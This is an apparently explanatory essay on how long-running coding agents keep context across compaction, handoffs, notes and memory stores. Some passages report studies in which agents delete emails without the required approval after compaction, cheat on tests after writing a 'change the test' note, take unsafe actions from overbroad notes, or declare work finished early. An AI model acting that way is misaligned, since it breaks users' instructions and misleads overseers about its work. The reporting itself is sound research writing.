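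A best-so-far score can't fall, so it would rise even if an agent were making random attempts. Stronger evidence of learning is that agents did better in one continuous run than with independent restarts. *EdgeBench* also estimates that the speed at which new models learn within a run has doubled about every three months since September 2025. The harness kept files and compaction, so these also contributed to the results.

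### A month of work in tokens

Suppose an agent takes a step every 30 seconds, and each step adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, commands and output. That comes to 180,000 tokens an hour, or about 30 million over the 167 hours a person works in a month. If the agent worked five times faster than a person, a project that takes a person a month would take it about 6 million tokens. Running around the clock for a calendar month, it would produce about 130 million.

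These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even the lowest figure is several times larger than the million-token windows of current models. At this rate, a window that size holds less than six hours of work.

The model also needs memory for the keys and values of everything in its context, because it would otherwise have to recalculate them for every new token. In a standard transformer, this stored state takes up

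2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is for storing both a key and a value. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called heads, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value. Tencent's Hy3 preview has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with a dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token needs 327,680 bytes, and a million tokens would need about 328 GB. The model's window is 256,000 tokens, perhaps partly for this reason. The text of a million tokens takes about 4 MB, while the model's 295 billion weights take 590 GB at the same precision. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs their own stored keys and values.

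### Whether attention's cost rules out very long contexts

Patel has argued that attention rules out very long contexts because its computation grows with the square of the context's length. Attention compares each token's query with every earlier key, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head in each layer. Going from 1 million to 30 million tokens would multiply the comparisons by 900. But the comparisons needed for each new token would grow only thirtyfold, provided the model has stored the earlier keys and values.

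Developers have several ways to reduce the computation and memory this takes. With sparse attention, each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes a model with a million-token window that selects 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, about 490 times fewer than standard attention would use for a token at the end of a full window. The model still has to score every earlier token to make the selection, so some of the computation still grows quadratically, but scoring takes less computation than attention and the model reuses its selections across layers. It also compresses each layer's keys and values into 512 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that comes to about 80 GB across all layers for a million tokens, plus a smaller amount for the index and token positions.

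Linear attention avoids the quadratic growth in computation by keeping a summary of fixed size and updating it with each token, so neither the memory nor the work per token grows with the text. But this summary has to lose some detail as the text gets longer. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* that two linear-attention models retained less from a sequence of tasks than transformers did, although their pattern of forgetting looked more human. Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. If Hy3 preview kept full attention in a quarter of its layers, its stored state for a million tokens would fall from 328 GB to 82 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the other layers. The number of comparisons would also fall to a quarter, but would still grow quadratically.

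Patel's argument holds for standard attention at unlimited length, but it doesn't rule out windows much longer than today's. With Hy4 preview's compression, 30 million tokens would need about 2.4 TB of memory for a single agent, more than the model's 770 billion weights take up at two bytes each. That would be expensive for routine coding but might be worth paying for on a project that would otherwise take an engineer a month.

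### Accuracy in longer contexts

A model may also use a long context less well than a short one. One reason is visible in the attention formula. Suppose that one earlier token matters, and that its score is higher than that of every other token by a margin m. With n tokens in the context, its share of the attention is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−m))

If the margin m is 10, the important token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep its share constant, m has to rise by 2.3 every time the context becomes ten times longer. Real models can do better because they have many heads and layers, and training on long texts can increase m. Sparse attention also helps. If the model selected 2,048 tokens and the important one was among them, that token would get 91% of the attention.

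In CL-bench, all the models that Dou and colleagues compared solved a smaller share of tasks as the input got longer, whether they reasoned a little or a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had the steepest decline, of more than 20% between inputs of up to 15,000 tokens and those of over 120,000. Length may not be the only cause, because longer contexts can also contain harder problems. The category in which models had to discover rules from data was the hardest, and it also had the longest inputs on average. Adding irrelevant text to the short tasks would show whether length alone lowers solving rates.

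Newer models haven't always been better at this. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower on CL-bench than GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues noticed that it struggled to follow a chain of causes over a long context. By mid-2026, however, extra context seems to have helped more than it hurt. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 with compaction set at 200,000 tokens and at a million, and reported that longer contexts improved retention. At the rate assumed above, an agent with the larger window can keep the failed date test and the reasoning behind its fix for most of a working day before the harness has to compact the context.

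## Summaries and handoffs when a run outgrows its context window

At the rate assumed earlier, an agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a three-week project in 24 hours and produce about 4.3 million tokens. That won't fit in a million-token window. The harness can compact the context and continue the same session, or it can end the session and hand the work to a new one through files. Many long runs do both.

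### Compaction step by step

If C is the limit on the context, h its current length and R the room the harness wants to keep free, the harness compacts when

C − h < R

Harnesses usually wait until the window is 90–95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Developers can also choose an earlier point. An example in the documentation page OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the limit at 200,000 tokens. A typical harness then takes four steps:

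1. It adds an instruction to the end of the history, asking the model to summarize the work so far.
2. The model writes the summary.
3. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and anything else it keeps word for word, and drops the rest.
4. The model continues the task from the new context.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction Codex uses to request a summary of progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue. When the model resumes, the summary appears below a note that another language model started the work.

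Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. The one in *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the most recent turns, and the one in *AutoCompact* (2026) keeps the original task. Claude Code keeps the five files the agent opened most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. These choices matter because summarizing an instruction can distort it.

A harness can also delay compaction by deleting old tool results. Anthropic considers this one of the safest methods, since an agent seldom needs the raw output of a command it ran hours ago. If it does, it can often run the command again.

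OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and reported that it had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI now also offers compaction on its servers, and Vercel documents its use with GPT-6 Astra. Server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that carries forward important state and reasoning. This item may preserve more than a written summary, but users can't read it to check whether an instruction survived.

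Training a model to write good summaries is hard because nobody can tell right away whether a summary is good. *CompactionRL* rewards the model's actions and summaries according to whether the whole task succeeded. But if a run with 20 compactions fails, that reward doesn't identify which summary caused the failure, or whether any did. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a training signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

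*AutoCompact* also trains the model to choose when to compact, ideally after finishing a stage of the work. The trained model passed fewer tasks when the researchers didn't compact at the points it chose. Compaction can therefore help an agent even before its context window is full, probably because models use shorter contexts better.

### Handing the project to a new session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that compaction alone was not enough for Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. The agent tried to build too much at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the app to work again. Later in the project, an agent would see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

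Anthropic's solution was to use the first session to set up the project. That session writes a script that starts the app, a progress file, and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also sets up Git, which records each saved version of the code. Each feature comes with steps for testing it, and later sessions may change only whether it is marked as passing. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document.

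In every later session, the agent first reads the progress file and the recent Git history, then starts the app and tests its basic functions. It fixes anything broken, picks one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a browser as a user would. Finally, it saves the code to Git and updates the progress file. Browser tests caught bugs that the agent had missed when reading the code. But the agent couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

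Newer models have made parts of this arrangement unnecessary. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction didn't solve this, but starting a fresh session did. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic ran it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages.

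The harness kept a planner, which expands a short request into a full specification, and an evaluator, which uses the finished app and reports faults. Opus 4.6 used it to build a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The builder agent had left both faults in place, so a separate check was still useful even with continuous context.

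### What repeated summaries lose

Suppose that each handoff, whether a compaction or a new session, keeps a needed fact with probability r. If the handoffs are independent, the fact survives n of them with probability

rⁿ

For r = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 0.36, so an agent would lose nearly two-thirds of such facts. Twenty handoffs is realistic, since the agent in the three-week example compacts 23 times, or about once an hour, if the harness compacts at 200,000 tokens and the new context starts at 20,000. To retain 90% of facts through 20 handoffs, each handoff would have to keep 99.5%.

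The formula assumes that all facts are equally at risk. If instead half of them always survive and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.9, the average for one handoff is still 95%, but 56% of all facts now survive 20 handoffs. Only 12% of the vulnerable half remains by then.

Salle and colleagues measured something similar on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first summary therefore kept about 69% of the rules and the tenth 36%. If every compaction had kept 69% of the remaining rules, only about 3% would have been left by the tenth. Differences between models probably explain part of this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average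 of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist.

Files change the calculation because an agent can reread them after any number of handoffs. Let q be the probability that a file contains the fact and the agent reads it when needed. If this is independent of what happens to the summaries, the fact is available with probability

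1 − (1 − q)(1 − rⁿ)

With q = 0.8, r = 0.95 and n = 20, this gives 87% instead of 36%. An agent that needs five independent facts at once would have all of them about 50% of the time with files, but only 0.6% without them. However, someone has to record each fact before a summary loses it, and q falls if a file goes out of date.

Better summaries can't solve the problem completely. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. During the Python migration, for example, one agent might reject a date library because it mishandles time zones, while another never tries it. If both summaries say only that the code uses the built-in date functions, neither agent can tell from its summary whether the library is worth trying. A longer summary could include why the library was rejected, but the agent would have to know in advance that this would matter.

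### Measured effects on success

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its steps, had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue. The agent then succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

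These figures probably exaggerate the damage in ordinary use. The agent could take only as many further steps as the successful run had needed, so some attempts would presumably have failed even with the full history. The summaries were also very short. In the coding tasks, the history averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens when it was compacted, which leaves only a few hundred tokens for the summary.

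When agents searched the web for an answer, their success rate fell from 52.9% with early compaction to 34.6% with late compaction, but in coding it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues also ran the coding tasks without any summary to measure how much the files contributed.

| What the coding agent had when it continued | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
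| Files as edited so far, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Files as edited so far, plus a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the latest point, the edited files added 56 percentage points and the summary added another 14. The files contained most of what the agent needed because they held the work itself. A web search leaves no such record, so the summary has to include all the evidence and every dead end.

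Salle and colleagues found much smaller effects in longer runs. They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in tasks that involved replicating research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The experiment had only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs per setting, so it could have missed moderate effects.

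They also tried several alternatives to ordinary summaries, and none did better. One saved the complete history to a file the agent could consult. This didn't help, perhaps because an agent has no reason to search for a fact it doesn't know is missing.

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unusually forgiving because the goal never changes and most of the progress is saved on disk, so they also examined 44 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of requests for features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a requested feature from half-finished code, but it can't tell from an untouched billing module that the developer said not to change it.

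*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was tidying an inbox under an instruction to get the user's approval before deleting emails. The agent deleted none without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user restated it after compaction, violations fell to 13. The task would look complete whether or not the agent had asked for approval, so a test of the final result could easily miss the unapproved deletions.

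Summaries can also introduce errors. In CompAct-Bench, failed runs whose summaries omitted something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than other failed runs. Summaries in runs that ended early more often presented a tentative conclusion as settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan it made from a fact it observed. The paper's method checks each summary against the history and removes unsupported entries. A simpler precaution is to ask for the information under separate headings. One prompt in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) has a heading for approvals, where the agent must give the exact answer it received, or "none".

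### Runs that lasted days or weeks

Several companies have kept coding agents working on one project for much longer than any context window would allow. In the best-documented case, from early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Carlini describes the work in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes two projects at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor.

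| | C compiler (Anthropic) | Web browser (Cursor) | Migration from Solid to React (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | Over three weeks |
| Scale | 16 agents, 100,000 lines | Hundreds of agents, over a million lines | 266,000 lines added, 193,000 removed |
| Human help | Designed the tests and harness, and changed them during the run | Designed the agents' roles and prompts | Review still to come |
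| Tests | 99% passed in most compiler test suites; builds Linux | None reported | Passed automatic and early checks |
| Known defects | Slow output, buggy assembler and linker, one missing component | None listed | None listed |

The compiler cost just under $20,000 and took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 for each of the 16 agents. Every session started in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment) with no context from the previous one. If the agents had relied on summaries alone and each handoff had kept 95% of the facts, about 0.2% would have remained after 125 sessions. Carlini's agents instead relied on the code, its Git history, the tests, and progress files that he told them to update frequently. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder.

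Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. New features began to break old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from saving such changes. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He wrote a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and gave each agent different files to compile correctly. As in the Bun migration, a person did some of the learning, but Carlini recorded it in tests rather than a rulebook.

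The agents never produced code compact enough for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other defects, but new features and fixes frequently broke existing functionality. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

Cursor first had its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file. The agents held on to tasks for too long, so twenty worked about as fast as two or three, and they avoided difficult problems. Lin's team then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them. After each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin still found fresh starts necessary to prevent drift and tunnel vision, whereas Anthropic had dropped them. The difference may come from the models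 or from the length of the runs, since Anthropic's lasted hours and Cursor's lasted days or weeks. Lin's finding also suggests that losing context can help an agent abandon a bad idea by removing the reasoning that led to it.

The Solid-to-React project, which replaced one tool for building web interfaces with another, closely resembles the three-week Python migration. It is good evidence that agents can keep making progress on a large change for weeks. But Lin reported on it before it had passed a careful review, and a reviewer might have found that the agents had ignored conventions that no automatic check covers. Three weeks was also how long the agents ran, not how long a person would have needed.

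### What code and tests leave out

Code preserves the result of a decision, and a test preserves a requirement in a form that any later session can check. If an agent breaks the date conversion on day 12, a test written for it on day 2 will fail, even if every summary since then has left out the requirement and the agent doesn't know it exists. But tests preserve only what someone thought to check. Carlini warns that they need to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agent will solve the wrong problem.

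The reasons behind code are easier to lose. For example, the migrated code might wait two seconds before contacting a payment service because the service rejects faster requests. If that reason isn't recorded, an agent in a later session may remove the delay to speed up the program. Patel ran into this problem when Claude Code undid improvements after compaction. A comment explaining the delay would probably prevent its removal, and a test that imitates the payment service would catch it.

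Failed attempts often leave no trace. If an agent spends two hours on a library that doesn't work and then restores the old code, the project looks the same as before, and the next session may try the same library. Carlini's agents often kept a running document of failed approaches when they were stuck on a bug, which could save a later session from repeating them. Such notes need to include the circumstances of the failure, because an approach that failed in the first week may work after other parts of the code have changed.

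Preferences are hard to preserve for a similar reason. Once the agent fixes what a reviewer objected to, the code no longer shows that anyone objected. If a preference can be written as a rule, a person can turn it into an automatic check. An engineer at the simulation company Flexcompute did this over three months of building software with agents. Each check began with a failure a person had noticed. By the end, the engineer no longer reviewed every line and opened many sessions just by asking the agent what to work on next.

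## Notes, memory stores and skills that agents write for themselves

In the Bun migration, the compiler project and Flexcompute's software, a person decided which lessons to keep and turned them into rules or tests. An agent working without such a person would have to choose and write down its own lessons. Some products already work this way. For example, Claude Code writes notes for itself by default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

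### The memory cycle

Suppose that on the third day of the Python migration, a test keeps failing even though the new code is correct. After 20 minutes, the agent discovers that the test is reading old results from a cache, where the program keeps results to avoid recomputing them. It clears the cache and the test passes. For a later session to benefit, the lesson "this test fails unless the cache is cleared" has to go through a cycle of five steps:

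1. The agent or the harness decides that the lesson is worth recording and puts it into words.
2. The harness stores the text outside the context window.
3. In a later session, the harness or the agent retrieves the text.
4. The model recognises that the lesson applies and clears the cache.
5. If someone changes the test, the agent corrects or deletes the lesson.

A lesson can be useless if the agent records it inaccurately, it is no longer true, the harness doesn't retrieve it or the model doesn't apply it. If there is an independent 90% chance of avoiding each problem, the lesson helps only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

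Memory systems differ mainly in what they record and how they change it later.

| Design | What it records | How a later session gets it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notepad | Whatever the model considers useful | The harness loads all of it | The model rewrites the whole text |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short facts from each exchange | A search finds the most similar facts | The model updates or deletes single facts |
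| Edited playbook (ACE) | Separate tips, with counts of how often each helped or harmed | The harness loads the playbook | Ordinary code adds or changes single tips |
| Skill files or code | A procedure for a type of task | The agent opens a file that seems relevant | The agent revises the file |

### Notepads and edited playbooks

With Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model reads its current notes and its latest attempt after each task, then writes a new version of the notes for the next task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this system on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the average score of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 51.9%.

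Rewriting all the notes is risky, however. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. A lesson about one test's cache would probably be lost in such a cut.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE to avoid this. It uses the same model in three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector works out what went right or wrong, and a curator turns the reflector's conclusions into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the model never has to rewrite the whole text. The generator also marks which entries helped or misled it. If clearing the cache stopped working, the entry recommending it would accumulate "harmful" marks.

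ACE scored 59.5% on AppWorld without seeing any correct answers, although it could see whether its code ran. It had first built a playbook on separate training tasks. Without this preparation it scored 56.1%, so a little under half of its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet may have come from the extra practice.

ACE was less reliable without good feedback. On a task of labelling items in financial reports, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE received the correct answer after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. The cache lesson is an easy case because the test either passes or fails. An agent trying to learn what makes a good podcast clip would get much less feedback of this kind.

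### Facts retrieved by similarity

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) described a system for remembering conversations. After each exchange, a model reads the exchange, the ten previous messages and a summary of the conversation, and extracts facts worth keeping. The system turns each fact into an embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the ten most similar facts already in memory. The model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

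When a user asks a question, the system searches for the facts with embeddings closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a memory m is

similarity = q·m / (|q| |m|)

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The main experiment used LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. Mem0 scored 66.9%, with a model grading the answers, compared with 61.0% for the best version of plain retrieval, which searched unedited pieces of the conversation, and 52.9% for ChatGPT's memory feature. Putting the full conversation in the context scored higher, at 72.9%, but required about 26,000 tokens per question, compared with about 1,800 for Mem0.

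LOCOMO mostly tests whether a system can find what somebody said. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether memory systems could learn from criticism. They used 11 datasets, including legal and academic writing, and had a model play a user who commented on each system's answers. They then tested the systems on new tasks. Neither Mem0 nor two other memory systems consistently did better than plain retrieval from the same documents and comments.

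Mem0's original result may still be sound, because Ai and colleagues found that existing memory systems beat simple keyword search on LOCOMO. Ai and colleagues think the systems failed elsewhere because they stored criticism as just another fact, without turning it into guidance for doing the next task differently. Most of the experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same criticism.

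Similarity search could also miss the cache lesson. Two weeks into the migration, a session might begin with a request to convert the invoice module, which has little in common with a note about clearing a cache. The error message from the failed test would match the note better, but the harness or the agent would have to search again at that point. Loading every note avoids this problem while there are few of them. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its notes in each session, so the agent would have to open the file to see a cache lesson on line 300.

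### Skill files that agents write

An agent could also put the lesson in a skill file for running the project's tests, with clearing the cache as the first step. Better still, it could write a script that clears the cache and then runs the tests. A later session could use the script without knowing why the cache matters. Agents have written reusable code before, for example in Voyager, a 2023 system that built a library of executable skills.

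*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write skill files. It used 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and fixing security bugs, each with two to six variants. A model wrote a skill file from the task description and one example, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the file on all the variants. Six models each wrote files using four methods.

| Who wrote the skill file, and how | Average success |
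|---|---|
| No file | 10.2% |
| Model, in one go | 30.4% |
| Model, revising after its own attempt | 31.1% |
| Model, revising after questions to a teacher | 27.5% |
| Model, following a structured writing procedure | 27.3% |
| People | 74.5% |

The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, closing about 45% of the gap between having no skill file and having a human-written one. In SkillsBench, by contrast, agents' own files brought no benefit on average. One reason for the difference may be that Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill file and could complete with a human-written one. This selection left plenty of room for improvement, and it also means human-written files would probably have a smaller advantage on ordinary tasks.

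On average, the agents' files covered only 37–41% of the key points needed for the tasks, compared with 93% for the human-written files. The agent opened 84% of the files written with the structured procedure and 60% of those written with a teacher's help, but success rates with the two kinds were almost the same, so getting an agent to open a file is not enough to make it succeed. About a third of the human-written files included scripts, but almost none of the agents' files did.

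More revision helped only when it brought new information. In a longer test on office tasks, a model revised its files over four rounds. Success rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model relied on its own review, but kept rising when it could question a teacher. However, the teacher had access to the human-written file, and few agents on a real project would have anyone so well informed to ask.

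### How repeated updates damage memory

Most of these experiments cover relatively few updates, whereas an agent on a three-week project might update its memory hundreds of times. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens over longer periods. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to learn from for 19 grid puzzles it could always solve without memory. When the model updated its memory after every puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote its memory from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage must have come from how the model updated its notes.

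They then restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory.

| What happened at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| It could only add entries, but could see the old ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No summarizing: the system kept the raw records of past attempts | 76.6% |

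This supports keeping entries separate, as ACE does. But ACE also usually did worse than raw records. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 58% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 79% with ACE and 90% with all the raw records in its context. ACE did better in some cases, such as AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, where it scored 74% and the best selection of raw records scored 70%.

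Letting a coding agent manage its own memory didn't solve the problem. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. Measuring from the peak probably exaggerates the declines somewhat, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Still, three of the four models tested ended up no better than without memory.

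The raw records from a three-week project wouldn't fit in the context window, so the agent would have to choose which to load. A reasonable compromise for the cache lesson would be a short note linked to the log of the session where the agent learned it. If the note later seemed wrong, the agent could check the log.

### When one failed test becomes a general rule

Each time a model rewrites a lesson, it may drop some of its conditions. "The invoice test fails unless the cache is cleared" could become "clear the cache when a test fails", and eventually "test failures are usually cache problems". Zhang, Lin and colleagues found this in a series of 15 simulated science tasks. A memory built up over the whole series contained overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate of memories written separately for each task.

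*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes an agent can make with its notes. It may write a note that covers more situations than its experience justifies, or it may write an accurate note and then apply it where it doesn't belong. Keeping the raw record prevents only the first mistake.

How much an overgeneralised note matters depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose that following it saves b minutes when it applies and costs c minutes when it doesn't. Following it is worthwhile on average only if the probability that it applies is greater than

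c / (b + c)

If clearing the cache takes two minutes and saves 20 when it works, the agent should try it even if it works only one time in ten. The note "when a test fails, change the test" is much more dangerous. Following it might save 20 minutes if the test is out of date, but if the test failed because of a bug that would take ten hours to repair later, changing the test would hide the bug. With those numbers, the agent should follow the note only if it is at least 97% sure the test is out of date.

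Liang and colleagues had agents repair a series of outdated tests for correct code that they couldn't edit. Changing the tests was correct in this case, and the agents often recorded it in their notes as a general procedure. The agents then worked on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of cases with the notes, compared with 29% without them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

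Agents also overgeneralized users' preferences. When users told them to stop asking for confirmation during minor clean-up jobs, 93% of the resulting notes were broader than the instruction. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without memory. Raw transcripts of the same conversations usually raised the rate less, but still considerably. The researchers deliberately chose tasks to which the notes shouldn't apply, so the experiment doesn't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary work.

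### When the test changes

In the second week of the migration, someone might change the test so that it no longer uses the cache. The note would then be out of date, and the agent would have to notice this.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, checks memories before using them. An agent stores each fact with references to the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026). A later agent reads those lines and, if they contradict the fact, stores a corrected version. When GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent references, agents consistently found the contradictions.

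This should work well for a fact such as "these three files must have the same version number", which an agent can check by looking at the files. The cache lesson is harder to check. Its reference would probably point to the test, but an update to the caching software could fix the problem without changing the test. The agent would then find the test unchanged and wrongly conclude that the note was still correct.

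Copilot also deletes memories that have gone unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation. An outdated note could therefore remain throughout a three-week project. A correct note about something that happens every two months would be deleted before the agent needed it again.

Even an agent that knows a memory is outdated may continue to rely on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with a stored memory, and found that models that recognised the conflict didn't always act on the new information. Finding the newest version of a fact isn't enough either, because old versions can remain in the context and contradict it. In *StaleBench* (2026), two systems had the same top search result on every query, but their answers differed in accuracy by at least 29.5 percentage points when the prompt didn't include dates. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026)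 recommends labelling old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or only of historical interest.

### Memory in current products

Coding agents now commonly have some form of memory. Claude Code saves build commands, debugging insights and users' preferences for each repository. Codex can save similar information, including known pitfalls, but users have to turn the feature on. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other documentation rather than rely on the agent's memories for them. Copilot's memory has been on by default for individual Pro subscribers since March 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In the code editor VS Code, an agent can vote down an outdated memory and store a replacement.

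Some companies also have a model review old memories in the background. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called dreaming, which runs on a schedule, looks for patterns across past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory. Daniel Vaughan's *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in June, which also corrects outdated facts. Reviewing many sessions together seems better than updating the memory after each one, given the results with the 19 puzzles. But if each review rewrites the previous review's conclusions, the same gradual damage could occur more slowly.

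### Remembering a lesson and working better because of it

One way to test whether an agent remembers the cache lesson is to start a new session and ask why the invoice test fails. A correct answer would show that the agent had recorded, stored and retrieved the lesson, but not that it would recall the lesson unprompted when the test failed during other work. *MemSyco-Bench* found the same problem with constraints: agents could recall them correctly but not choose the option that best satisfied them.

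A better test would give the agent new migration work during which the invoice test fails, and compare its results with and without its notes. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) takes this approach. Its later software tasks contain traps that earlier lessons should help an agent avoid, and its main measure is whether the final code passes its tests.

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from GitHub's randomised comparison of Copilot with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. They rated 77% of Copilot's code-review comments positively with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant.

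The merge rate measures performance, so this is stronger evidence than a high LOCOMO score. Memory reduced the share of rejected or abandoned pull requests by about two-fifths, from 17% to 10%. Developers may have merged more because the code followed their conventions better, which would still be a benefit of learning on the job. But GitHub didn't report whether the benefit increased as the agent gained experience with a repository. The whole improvement could have come from a few conventions recorded on the first day, whereas an engineer on a three-week migration would still be learning in the third week.

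## Updating a model's weights after deployment

Notes help an agent only if it writes down the lesson, finds it again and applies it. If the lesson were in the model's weights, the agent wouldn't have to find it, and training might also capture skills that nobody can put into words. Developers already know how to train a model on new examples, but it is harder to do so with only the data from one project and without damaging the model's existing abilities.

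### How one training step can damage an old ability

Each training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Suppose a simple model chooses how many spaces to indent code. It uses w spaces on a company's old projects and w + u on its new project, where w and u are weights. The old projects need 2 spaces and the new one needs 4. The model starts with w = 2 and u = 0, so it indents the old projects correctly but is two spaces short on the new one.

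The squared error on the new project is (w + u − 4)². Its slope with respect to either weight is 2(w + u − 4), which is −4 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.25, a training step adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to each weight, so that

w = 3, u = 1

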